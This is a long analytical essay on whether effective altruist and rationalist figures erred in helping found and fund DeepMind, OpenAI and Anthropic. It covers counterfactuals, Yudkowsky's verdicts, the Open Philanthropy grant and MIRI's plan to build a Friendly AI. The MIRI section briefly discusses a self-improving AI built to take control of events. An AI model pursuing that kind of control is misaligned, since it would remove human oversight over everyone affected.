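# How effective altruist and rationalist leaders judge, in hindsight, their own part in the rise of the AI labs

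## The decisions under review and the questions a retrospective can answer

Since about 2010, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out or disempower humanity have helped the companies now building it. They made introductions, gave grants, bought shares and joined the research teams. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic all received such help in their early years. All three are now frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the people who helped them have argued for years, with their critics and with each other, about whether helping was a mistake.

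### Two communities and their main figures

Most of the helpers came from one or both of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given money and time, and many of its members came to put AI risk first. Its favorite tool is expected value, which means multiplying the probability of each possible result by how good or bad it would be, adding up the products, and choosing the option with the highest total. *Empire of AI* (2025) recounts a 2013 paper in which William MacAskill, a cofounder of the movement, used this arithmetic to argue for taking a morally murkier job, getting rich and giving the money away rather than working for a charity. By that argument, a person may take part in something doubtful if doing so has the best expected result. Several of the decisions below follow the same pattern.

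The rationalists are the community that grew around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has warned for two decades that powerful AI would end in disaster. The community was partly a means of getting that warning across. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at MIRI, explained this in an October 2025 conversation that the rationalist writer Zack M. Davis transcribed. She said people made errors of reasoning whenever Yudkowsky talked to them about AI, so he set out to teach reasoning first. When LessWrong began, it banned discussion of threats to humanity's survival.

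The two communities are hard to separate, so it is safer to ask what a named person did than what "the EAs" did. In the same conversation, Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, claimed that the rationalists had created EA, though the usual history credits MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord. The communities also shared funding. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years from EA's biggest funder to MIRI, a year after the funder gave it $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research. Some people also disown the labels. The journalist Cade Metz remarked to Davis and the others that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was about the 43rd person to sign a well-known EA giving pledge and now says he is not an effective altruist.

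The names that matter most are these:

- Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board.
- Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money together with his wife, Cari Tuna. Alexander Berger was its chief executive in mid-2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion in grants, according to Wikipedia's *Open Philanthropy*.
- Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype, invests in AI companies and pays for safety research.
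- Paul Christiano led safety research at OpenAI and has since joined the board of the foundation that controls it.
- Richard Ngo is a safety researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI.
- Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong.
- Wei Dai, a computer scientist who proposed an early form of digital money, writes on decision theory and AI risk.
- Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was EA's most famous donor until it collapsed; a jury convicted him of fraud in 2023.

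### What they did

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky introduces DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel | Thiel invests $2 million or a little more |
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI amid talk of AI risk | About $1 billion in pledges |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy makes a grant to OpenAI and gets a board seat | $30 million |
| 2017–2021 | Christiano leads alignment research at OpenAI; other safety researchers also work inside the labs | Labor, not money |
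| May 2021 | Tallinn leads Anthropic's first large investment round; Moskovitz joins | $124 million (whole round) |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried leads the next round; Tallinn joins again | $580 million (whole round) |

The founding of OpenAI differs from the other decisions because none of the people under review founded the lab, though their ideas influenced its founding. Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a New York Times profile. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Musk and Altman wanted a virtuous rival to Google, which by then owned DeepMind. He added that all the early labs began with people saying they mustn't destroy humanity.

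Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, estimated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 3% of OpenAI's eventual endowment but more than all the funder's other AI safety grants combined. It was eight times what MIRI got that year. Open Philanthropy wanted a say in OpenAI's governance, and OpenAI listed Karnofsky among its directors a little over two years after it was founded.

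Arguments about the researchers constantly refer to alignment work, which tries to make AI systems want or do what people intend, and capabilities work, which makes the systems more able. The OpenAI Foundation credits Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, with foundational work on RLHF, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. That work counts as alignment, but people dispute whether it was also capabilities work. The difficulty of separating the two is even clearer with the founders of Anthropic, who had left OpenAI, as Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, it listed the team's earlier research, which included GPT-3, then the best-known language model; scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as models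 grow; a paper on concrete safety problems; and another on learning from human preferences.

Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic after its founding, in a round announced when the company already had about 40 staff and a body of published research, though retellings sometimes count him among the founding investors. The timing matters because money may have quite different effects at a company's founding than a year later. Neither announcement includes the amount each investor put in, so the totals in the table don't show how much any one person contributed.

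### What "was it a mistake?" asks

The question sounds simple, and people tend to answer it with a yes or a no. It runs together at least four others:

1. Did the act change events?
2. If so, did it change them for the worse?
3. Was the choice unsound, given what the person could know at the time?
4. Is the person answerable for it even if someone else would have done the same?

Whether an act changed events depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so one has to estimate it from circumstances such as who else had money, who else was asking, and how far along the project was. The estimate also has to concern an effect the act could have had. OpenAI already existed, with large pledges behind it, when Open Philanthropy made its grant, so it makes no sense to credit or blame the grant for OpenAI's existence. It is fair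 to ask what the money and the board seat changed inside the organization, but that is harder to answer.

A claim that a change was for the worse is a claim about its net effect, meaning the good it did minus the harm, measured against an alternative course of events, the baseline. The baseline has to be stated because a different one can change whether the net effect is good or bad. If the baseline is a world without Anthropic, the company's early investors may look reckless to someone who fears the race between labs. If it is a world where ordinary venture capitalists funded Anthropic instead, the same investors may look harmless or even useful. The investors themselves prefer the second baseline.

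Most accusations of harm in these disputes are that someone accelerated AI, meaning that they brought forward the date at which it reaches a given level of ability. The usual argument is that acceleration is bad because it leaves less time to solve alignment. But if an action brings both capabilities and alignment research forward by a year, the gap between them stays the same, though governments and the public still have a year less to prepare. An action can also change who builds a system without changing when it is built. The claim that an action sped things up therefore describes only part of its net effect.

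A decision was sound if its expected value was favorable, given the probabilities and stakes a careful person would have assigned at the time. A mistake in judgment is a choice that was unsound on what was known then, and a sound choice can still turn out badly. The best protection against hindsight is what people wrote beforehand, and such writing exists for OpenAI's early plan to share its work openly. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, an essay from soon after OpenAI's founding, granted that openness made sense if AI would pass slowly from below human ability to above it. It then warned of a sudden jump, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom also feared. So a critic of that plan doesn't need hindsight. Still, an earlier objection doesn't by itself show that a choice was unsound, since somebody has objected in print to nearly everything.

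Consequences help least in settling whether someone is answerable for their part in what happened. Suppose a man drives the getaway car in a robbery, and another driver would have taken his place. He made no difference to the robbery, but courts would still convict him, and most people would think them right. Someone who judges acts purely by their effects will find this puzzling or justify the punishment as a way to deter other drivers, while someone who thinks that taking part in a wrong is itself wrong will find it straightforward. EA leans toward judging acts by their effects, and the difference between these two views explains much of the misunderstanding in this debate.

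### One introduction, four answers

In 2010 DeepMind was a London start-up with no product. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, who became its first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014. The profile that DT Next reprinted gives this account. Mallaby puts Thiel's investment at $2 million, while Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), drawing on the New York Times, puts it at about $2.25 million.

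Thiel's money was very likely decisive. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to back an AI company whose first product was clearly more than a decade away. That may be slightly too strong. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, the podcaster Tim Ferriss read out a passage from Mallaby's book about David Gammon, an eccentric financier who was the closest Hassabis had come to a real investor, though evidently not a sufficient alternative to Thiel.

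DeepMind would probably have got its money without Yudkowsky's introduction. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, and told the Times that he had prepared for their meeting for a year, as Business Insider relates, with an opening line about the tension between the bishop and the knight. After that much planning, he would probably have found another way to start the conversation. Mallaby's short version of the story has Hassabis meeting Thiel at a Singularity conference in San Francisco and does not mention Yudkowsky. But the Singularity Summit was itself a project of Yudkowsky's institute, which sold the name in 2012, as Davis notes. It is much less clear that DeepMind would have got the money without the conference.

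Let *p* be the chance that Hassabis would have missed Thiel without Yudkowsky's help, and *q* the chance that DeepMind would have folded without Thiel. The probability that the introduction decided the company's survival is then *p* × *q*. If *p* is one in four and *q* is one in two, figures chosen only to illustrate the method, the result is one in eight. Someone who believes that human survival is at stake cannot dismiss a one-in-eight chance, even though it means the introduction probably made no difference to whether DeepMind survived.

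If Thiel would not have funded DeepMind without the introduction, the next question is whether the introduction did harm. DeepMind's software beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and its work on predicting the shapes of proteins, which may help in designing medicines, won a Nobel Prize. But by Mallaby's account to the Council on Foreign Relations, Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded both of them, came away wanting to do AI too, tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and then set up OpenAI with Altman as a competitor. If that is right, without Thiel's check OpenAI might have started later or not at all, and the introduction could have sped up AI considerably. DeepMind's founders did at least know that the technology might be dangerous. Shane Legg, one of them, said so in a 2009 lecture that Mallaby credits with leading to the company. Mallaby also told Ferriss that when a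 listener asked how anyone would stop such a machine, Legg repeated the question and giggled, so it is debatable how much difference that knowledge made.

In 2010, most investors would have expected DeepMind to fail, so an introduction to it would have seemed harmless. But Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that a superhuman AI could be catastrophic, and Legg's lecture had forecast superintelligence for about 2030. Given those beliefs, the small chance that DeepMind would succeed should have weighed heavily. The profile does not record what Yudkowsky knew of the founders' plans or what he hoped Thiel would do, so we cannot judge whether his choice was sound at the time.

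If helping DeepMind was wrong, the likelihood that Hassabis would have reached Thiel anyway doesn't excuse Yudkowsky, just as a getaway driver isn't excused because someone else would have driven. In Yudkowsky's favor, an introduction is a small contribution, and Thiel, Hassabis and Google's managers all made free choices afterward that mattered far more. One could consistently hold that the introduction changed nothing, that DeepMind's rise was still bad, that Yudkowsky was careless to make the introduction given his views, and that he owes an account of it. It would also be consistent to think that the introduction made things much worse but that he had no good way of knowing this in 2010.

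## When a warning inspires the builders: Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky has often discussed OpenAI at length, but he seems to have said almost nothing in public about introducing DeepMind's founders to Thiel. People who discuss his verdict tend to confuse the claim that OpenAI's founding was a disaster with the claim that he himself made a mistake, either by spreading the idea of superhuman AI among people who then set out to build it or by helping them meet investors. He has made the first claim many times, in about the strongest terms possible. Forum users often say he has made the second as well, with little evidence.

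### What he has said about OpenAI

The 2021 posts came out of a Twitter argument about the social status of billionaires. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had wrecked humanity's chances of survival, and that nothing else the people involved had done in their lives was as important. He said the net impact of their lives was their share of the harm "plus a rounding error". LessWrong users debated the posts in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* (2021). One objected that Musk had also privatized spaceflight. Another replied that this hardly matters on Yudkowsky's premises, because rockets barely change humanity's odds of survival.

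That reply rests on simple arithmetic. If the launch lowered the chance of survival by one percentage point, the expected loss is 80 million of the eight billion people alive, and far more counting people not yet born. But the same arithmetic also implicates anyone who contributed even slightly to the launch. A writer on the EA Forum pointed out in 2021 that this seemed to include everyone who had popularized AI risk. Yudkowsky himself accused only the people involved in the launch.

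In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new mission was "Death With Dignity". TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) calls this an admission of defeat and reports that he put humanity's chances of survival at zero. But he expressed no regret in the announcement. He wrote that MIRI was not sad to have tried, because it would have been much sadder to wonder at the end whether a serious effort might have been enough.

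Yudkowsky gave his fullest account in February 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. In *Full Transcript* (2023), he recalls a conference on the risk of AI disaster that Musk attended. He had hoped this was the moment when powerful people would notice the danger. He said the conference led instead to OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". He said he cried late at night in 2015, then kept fighting until he ran out of things he felt able to try.

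Yudkowsky's objection to OpenAI's original plan to share its technology with everyone was mainly technical. Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe. If somebody does find a method, he expects it to work by limiting how much thinking power the system uses on a task, and anyone with a copy could remove those limits. An AI strong enough to protect the world could therefore destroy it in other hands. Musk had compared AI to summoning a demon, and Yudkowsky said OpenAI's solution was to put a summoning circle in every household. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that Musk favored openness because his friends had been calling him a Luddite and it sounded like something they would approve of.

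OpenAI didn't keep to that plan for long. In a 2016 email made public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. By the time of the podcast, OpenAI was selling its technology rather than giving it away. Yudkowsky called that an improvement, but not enough of one, because the company was still generating hype, drawing money into the field and goading Google into calling Google's founders back to work on AI. He said that if he were made dictator of OpenAI, he would rename it ClosedAI, stop the publicity, sell quietly to businesses and look for systems that were easier to align, though he still expected to fail. His case against OpenAI therefore has to rest mostly on the race to build AI rather than on openness.

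He has kept to this view since. The journalist Julia Longoria interviewed him at a rationalist gathering in the summer of 2024. In her report, which The TED AI Show rebroadcast in 2025 as *The magic intelligence in the sky*, he says that he was there to stop things from going terribly, that they are going terribly, and that "I did not get the thing I wanted". In October 2025 he told the podcaster Ezra Klein that on the day OpenAI launched, he realized that "humanity probably wasn't going to survive". Markowitz made that line the lead item of a newsletter, *Will AI save us or destroy us?* No statement from 2026 has surfaced in which he revises this view.

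Both of Yudkowsky's accounts of how he felt in 2015 date from years afterward, when he had already declared the cause lost. People tend to remember their past feelings as more like their present ones than they were. He said on Bankless that he had waited because hardly anyone would have understood him in 2015, and that he could say what he had been thinking only when AI had become visibly powerful.

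### Has he admitted to making things worse?

One forum commenter wrote that, by Yudkowsky's own admission, his main achievement was getting many people interested in AI and helping OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, which left the world much worse off by his own standards. The commenter gave no source. Someone who replied vaguely remembered similar remarks but could recall only one, that everyone had been getting along until Musk blew it all up. That remark repeats the 2021 complaint and blames Musk rather than Yudkowsky himself. No statement has surfaced in which Yudkowsky says that his warnings, or his help to DeepMind, did more harm than good.

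He has conceded some smaller points. He told the Bankless hosts that the interview they were recording would most likely do more harm than good. He was worried about listeners rushing in with clever solutions that don't work, which is a different harm from listeners founding companies. But he also acted on the argument that warnings backfire when he declined to name a project he considered more advanced than OpenAI, because people might want to work there. When the hosts asked what they should take away, he said "don't make this thing worse", then granted that this was a weak message from someone who was pointing people to the field at all.

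Yudkowsky said that most of MIRI's research hadn't panned out, and that this was respectable because nobody could have known in advance. He distinguished this bad outcome from a mistake in judgment. He has also written that it was a "huge, huge mistake" not to spend more money on alignment when the field was small and weird, but Ngo, who quotes the line, isn't sure whose mistake Yudkowsky meant. On Bankless, he gave himself and MIRI credit that the world isn't walking into the danger completely blind.

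Longoria goes further than Yudkowsky does, saying that in his mind the message backfired. Her inference is reasonable given his mood, but he could think that his audience ignored him without thinking that he should have kept quiet.

Yudkowsky could defend himself on the second claim by arguing that people can't avoid a danger they have never heard of, so somebody had to warn them, and very few others were willing to in the 2000s. But that only compares what he did with saying nothing. A more demanding comparison is with warning more selectively, for example by writing for researchers and regulators while avoiding investors and anyone who wanted to start an AI company. Since he judged OpenAI's founders by their net impact, he should also estimate his own.

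### From the warning to a race

The argument that Yudkowsky did make things worse rests on a series of claims, each of which needs separate evidence. He persuaded people that superhuman AI was possible and would matter more than anything else. Some of them were entrepreneurs, who became interested in building it. Rich people in the same circle of believers paid for it. Once there were two serious labs, they raced, and the race brought dangerous AI closer.

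The obvious evidence for the first step is Altman's remark, in DT Next, that Yudkowsky was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was in a position to know, but he was talking about a man who was publicly accusing OpenAI of endangering everyone. According to The TED AI Show, Altman also said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as broadly capable as a person. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist who found Yudkowsky's writing when she was 15, thought Altman was being a little cruel.

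What Altman wrote in 2015 is better evidence, because he wrote it before there was a dispute to win. In an email to Musk, he said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he said there were many dinners that year, including many with Musk, and that the famous one was explicitly about AI. Yudkowsky's idea was clearly circulating, since people don't wonder about stopping a technology they think is harmless. But Altman's stated reason for acting was Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. If Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI, it may have been as much because he had helped DeepMind as because of his warning.

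Musk's case is less clear. In 2014 he said that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and he seems to have read the LessWrong thought experiment about a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips. But Mallaby's account, in which Musk got his interest from Hassabis, explains his behavior about as well.

Piper has a good explanation of why the warning might have this effect. She says Yudkowsky was arguing both that AI smarter than humans was possible, perhaps within our lifetimes, and that it would be extraordinarily hard to get right. In 2010 most people thought such AI was a century away, so he had to convince them of the first claim before they would listen to the second. Anyone who warns of something that sounds impossible has the same problem. She thinks the founders accepted the first claim but not the second.

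Some founders had certainly heard both. In 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, to argue about what MIRI was doing. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript. Amodei pointed out that nobody could see inside the systems then learning to recognize images, and that nobody was building them with safety in mind. But he doubted that an AI made with such parts would necessarily be dangerous, because it might well understand the parts and their limitations itself. He asked how far down in a system one had to start thinking about its goals.

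Yudkowsky's answer was more moderate than his reputation. He was happy to attach a well-understood statistical vision system to a safe design, but he was gloomy about starting with a big conglomeration of AI parts and trying to add safety afterward. He was most nervous about any system that could rewrite itself, since one bad change might permanently twist its purpose. Steinhardt saw more of a sliding scale, in which the more technical safety work people did, the later in the process they could add safety.

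Amodei heard the second claim from Yudkowsky in person, asked sensible questions about it and came away with a different view. He later worked at OpenAI and then founded Anthropic. His case weakens the view that the warning failed because people took in only half of it, since a clearer explanation might not have changed what he did.

The next question is whether Hassabis needed Yudkowsky to reach Thiel for funding. Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which draws on an interview with Thiel, suggests that Yudkowsky supplied more than an introduction. Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had ever recommended to him, and the endorsement "meant a lot". Legg remembers Yudkowsky describing the founders as some of the smartest people in AI, with a really ambitious company. Hassabis might have got the meeting on his own, but he would have lacked that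 endorsement. If it makes it twice as likely that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky, the illustrative one-in-eight chance that he decided the company's survival becomes one in four. But Mallaby also reports that Luke Nosek, a partner in Thiel's fund, was the main force behind the first investment, so Thiel's respect for Yudkowsky may have mattered less than Thiel remembers.

If Legg's memory is roughly right, Yudkowsky knew in 2010 that these were very able people with very large ambitions, and he recommended them anyway. A commenter wrote in 2026 that Yudkowsky had by 2010 turned from wanting AI sooner to wanting it safe, but that his institute as a whole had not.

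A participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* gives the most concrete account of the last step, from two labs to a race. They argued that because of OpenAI there were two world-leading labs instead of one, which made coordination much harder. They also said OpenAI made it respectable to publish everything and shameful to hold back, and that by publishing its language models and scaling laws, it showed other companies where the profits were. The same person granted that more labs would probably have appeared anyway and that the discoveries would have come eventually, so they were alleging that OpenAI sped up these developments and did some damage to the field's habits.

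Yudkowsky complained that OpenAI had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation", but others in the discussion weren't convinced that there had been much cooperation to destroy. One doubted that it would have lasted six years anyway. Another had always assumed that the race was out of control, with competitors nobody could list. A third argued that DeepMind, which had far more resources than OpenAI, could have scaled up something like GPT-3 much faster if it had built it first. That would have left less time between seeing what advanced AI looks like and having it. This is an argument about overhang, meaning unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could later allow a sudden jump in ability.

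Someone else defended publication by comparing it to the nuclear arms treaties, which depended on each side being able to check what the other was doing. This person argued that labs that always publish have less to fear from one another and can stop and think. The reply was that publishing to everyone brings in more competitors, and that leading labs can share with each other privately instead. That seems right, although nobody explained how rivals would come to trust each other enough to do so.

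OpenAI's founders had plainly absorbed much of the warning, but they also saw themselves as racing, as a page from co-founder Greg Brockman's 2017 journal, produced in the lawsuit, shows. Brockman remarks that they will soon look back on the days when DeepMind was the only enemy. Musk answers that he doesn't want to pave the road to hell with good intentions. Sutskever says they mustn't create AGI before making it act in humanity's interests.

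The evidence for the race is therefore quite strong, but the evidence that Yudkowsky's warning in particular started it is weaker. Google's money and DeepMind's results would have attracted rivals eventually, regardless of what anyone wrote on a blog. His help to DeepMind gets less attention but may be the larger part of his contribution.

### Builders who had heard the warning

Some people thank him for the same history. The person who half remembered the tweet about Musk thought Yudkowsky was completely wrong to see it as a defeat. Ten years earlier, they had expected the first AGI to come from finance, or from a company like Facebook or Microsoft with no interest in the danger. Instead, the leading labs were OpenAI and DeepMind, whose founders at least took the danger seriously, and this person credited Yudkowsky with the change.

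This argument is strongest if somebody would have built the same systems at about the same time anyway. In that case, the warning changed only who built them, and a founder who has worried about catastrophe is surely a little better than one who hasn't. If the warning also made the systems arrive sooner, the founders' good intentions have to make up for the lost time, so it matters what they did because of those intentions.

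Yudkowsky did not think the labs' safety efforts amounted to much. He said on Bankless that OpenAI had an alignment department because some of its early funders had asked about ethics, and the company had replied, in effect, that it could buy some ethics. He thought the labs took one or two ideas from safety research and otherwise went as fast as they could. He said that caring is easy to fake, and the heads of the major labs seemed to him openly contemptuous of the problem. In 2021, a LessWrong user argued that OpenAI's safety researchers, most of whom had left by then, could probably have worked at DeepMind instead, so one can't count their work as a benefit of founding OpenAI.

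Yet Yudkowsky didn't treat all the labs alike. In *Full Transcript*, while on sabbatical, he named Anthropic as one of the places he might work afterward, although he wasn't sure its leaders were focused enough on safety. This suggests he thought builders who had heard the warning were better than the rest.

OpenAI's defenders also argue that by releasing useful but obviously flawed products, the company let ordinary people see what AI was like and made public discussion of the danger more concrete and sensible. Yudkowsky partly agrees, saying he could speak openly only once the technology had become impressive, but he thinks the change came too late to help. On Bankless he said that anyone hoping for a political solution hadn't understood the technical problem. People who believe governments can still act will give more weight to the better public discussion than he does.

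### MIRI's plan to build a safe AI itself

Most of Yudkowsky's critics object to what he inspired others to do, but in 2026 Wei Dai objected to what MIRI itself had planned. He was answering an essay by Ngo, who accuses the alignment field of producing the opposite of what it wanted. Ngo had also criticized Karnofsky for taking eight years to accept that AGI was dangerous. Wei Dai pointed out that MIRI had spent about as long planning to build a Friendly AI, its old name for a superhuman AI with good goals. A small team, possibly with just one philosopher, would build an AI that repeatedly improved itself. He said that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, it would have funded that plan. He took this as one more sign that humans in general are very bad at strategy and philosophy.

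The 2013 conversation partly supports him. Asked what MIRI was doing, Yudkowsky said that civilization didn't seem to be handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The strategy was to find people who could map out the theoretical problems and enough money to pay them. He had never had much hope of making somebody else's AGI project safe by handing over a set of results decades later, just before it destroyed the world. He thought the builders would have to have cared about safety from the start, far more than anyone then did. But he added that the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement. Karnofsky evidently found the plan unclear too, because one of his three main questions was whether MIRI should focus on building its own AI or on producing research that anyone could use. He also asked whether the technical work would be useful to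 anybody and whether MIRI was trying to attract the right people.

Two years later Yudkowsky hoped that Musk would be the powerful person who finally noticed. That doesn't fit well with what he told Karnofsky, and it suggests that MIRI's leaders had no settled idea of how their warnings were supposed to affect the people who heard them.

Ngo asked Wei Dai for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Wei Dai said he knew of no clear retraction until much later, and that Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, had told him some time after 2016 that it was recruiting for a serious push toward AGI. He acknowledged that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would look after humanity's interests in general and toward one that would carry out a single task big enough to stop anyone else from destroying the world, but he didn't think this changed much. Ngo suspected that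 Wei Dai was overstating how serious MIRI was about building its own AGI.

Ngo's main reply was that, either way, the plan failed gracefully. Its first step was agent foundations, the attempt to work out mathematically what it means for something to have goals and reason about itself. MIRI got stuck there, and nobody was worse off. OpenAI, by contrast, put money and computing power into systems that it didn't understand. If MIRI had succeeded, Ngo argued, it would have understood agency much better and been less confused about what to do next. Another commenter said more bluntly that MIRI's attempt to solve alignment hadn't made the world's situation significantly worse.

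That is a fair description of what happened, but it is weaker as a defense of the decision, because a plan also has to be sound if it succeeds. If a small group had solved the theory and believed, perhaps wrongly, that it was ready to build a machine that would rewrite itself and take control of events, the mistake would have been as large as any that Yudkowsky accuses OpenAI of. Ngo is betting that people who had got that far would have known enough to stop. They might have, but success would also have made them more confident.

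Good theory might also have helped other people build AI faster. One commenter noted that the mathematics of rational choice, which nobody developed for AI, gave researchers the idea of a reward and so may have sped up reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward. Ngo accepts that he still has to explain why agent foundations would help alignment more than capabilities. A former MIRI research associate, whom one of the field's papers credits with its main result, loves the subject but doesn't think it has much to do with aligning today's AIs. If he is right, MIRI's plan was harmless mostly because it was irrelevant to those systems, and more money in 2016 would have produced more mathematics but little help in aligning them.

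## Support in exchange for influence: Karnofsky, the OpenAI grant and Christiano's board seat

In 2013 Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's theories would be useful to the people who eventually built advanced AI. Four years later he took a more direct approach. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, which was building advanced AI, $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In September 2026 Christiano took a similar approach, without a grant, by joining the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI. This approach works only if one worried director's influence on the others outweighs the help that the director's support gives the company.

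### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Hoffman quoted the passage in April 2017 while arguing about the grant with readers of his blog. Defenders of the grant still cite it to show that the aim wasn't to make OpenAI go faster. But Open Philanthropy also wrote in that passage that general support for OpenAI would probably do good in itself, so it didn't see OpenAI having more money as a harm that the board seat had to outweigh.

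Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's founders when they talked, at the launch, about distributing AI widely. It thought this might turn out well, or badly if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. It added that OpenAI's recent statements were closer to its own view, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement but wouldn't be surprised to find some later. Its concern about wide distribution was roughly Yudkowsky's objection to openness, put much more mildly.

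Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Critics call this a conflict of interest, and it obviously was one. It also makes it harder to judge how much the board seat added, because Karnofsky could already exchange views with two OpenAI researchers at home. The seat gave him a vote and the standing to question managers outside his household.

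Hoffman argued that EA's main funder had given up a lot for the board seat. OpenAI had a billion dollars in pledges and hardly needed the $30 million, so it must have been getting something else, which he thought was an endorsement. He worried that someone who didn't already follow AI safety, deciding a year later where to put their resources, would see that the funder backed OpenAI, hear no criticism from it, and assume there was a consensus.

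One reader replied that OpenAI had famous founders and was already hiring whoever it wanted, so it didn't need Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Another pointed out that pledged money isn't necessarily available to spend, so $30 million could be a much larger share of OpenAI's usable funds than of the total pledged. Hoffman answered that this would make things worse, because the grant would then substantially enlarge an organization whose mission, in his view, increased the risk.

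The reader was probably right about the money. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was roughly $32 million. The grant's first-year $10 million was nearly a third of that. OpenAI might still have found the money elsewhere, but describing the grant as 3% of its endowment is misleading, because most of that endowment had only been promised.

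### Karnofsky's verdict

In *Holden Karnofsky*, a podcast interview from January 2023, Patel asked Karnofsky how he thought about grants that might do harm, and gave OpenAI as the example. They probably recorded it some months earlier, because Karnofsky mentions Bankman-Fried as one of the billionaires who want to do as much good as possible, and people in EA would not have said that so casually after FTX collapsed in November 2022. If so, he was speaking before ChatGPT was released at the end of that month, when it was easier to doubt that OpenAI had started a race.

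Karnofsky accepted the main criticism in principle. He said faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he also thought OpenAI had done a number of good things, had set some important precedents, and was probably more interested in the dangers than whatever company would have existed in its place. He didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though he called the question highly debatable.

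He then judged the grant separately from the company. He said that much of the point had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that this had brought benefits. In the transcript, his overall verdict is that he does *not* regard it as one of Open Philanthropy's better grants, "not one of the worse ones". The sentence doesn't make sense as printed, and everything he said before it was in the grant's favor, so he almost certainly meant that it was one of the better ones.

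That is a weak defense of the grant's net effect. Since OpenAI already existed, the grant should be compared with an OpenAI without Karnofsky on its board. His only comment to Patel on that comparison was that being there had helped, and he didn't name any decision that went differently because of him.

He was clearer about what would make a grant unsound. It would be irresponsible, he said, to enter a field on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be badly wrong. He thought a funder that had done its homework and still expected more good than harm should go ahead and accept that there would sometimes be unintended side effects. He didn't say what homework Open Philanthropy had done on OpenAI, or whether it had asked what would happen once OpenAI needed far more money than donors could give. So he left open whether the choice was sound given what people knew in 2017. He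 also didn't say whether he would be responsible for harm that somebody else would have caused anyway.

Elsewhere in the interview Karnofsky described his job as finding ten things to try and letting nine of them fail embarrassingly, in the hope that the tenth makes up for the rest. This is a good way to run a foundation when failure only wastes money, as with a malaria study, but a failed attempt to steer an AI lab by funding it also leaves the lab richer. Karnofsky evidently saw the difference, since he told Patel that he tried to be a little conservative about negative effects. But the OpenAI grant relied heavily on that caution, because he had had little time to learn how to judge which lab to back. Only three years earlier, in 2014, by his own account, he couldn't see how anyone would do anything useful about AI risk.

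Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since 2025. He now has an employer's interests to consider and has seen much more of how OpenAI turned out, so his answer to Patel is a poor guide to what he would say today.

### Four years on the board

Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2019 OpenAI restructured so that it could raise capital. It said that the nonprofit would stay in control, and that most directors would be independent and hold no equity. Board meetings are private, so outsiders don't know whether Karnofsky fought for those protections or voted for a plan that others had already written.

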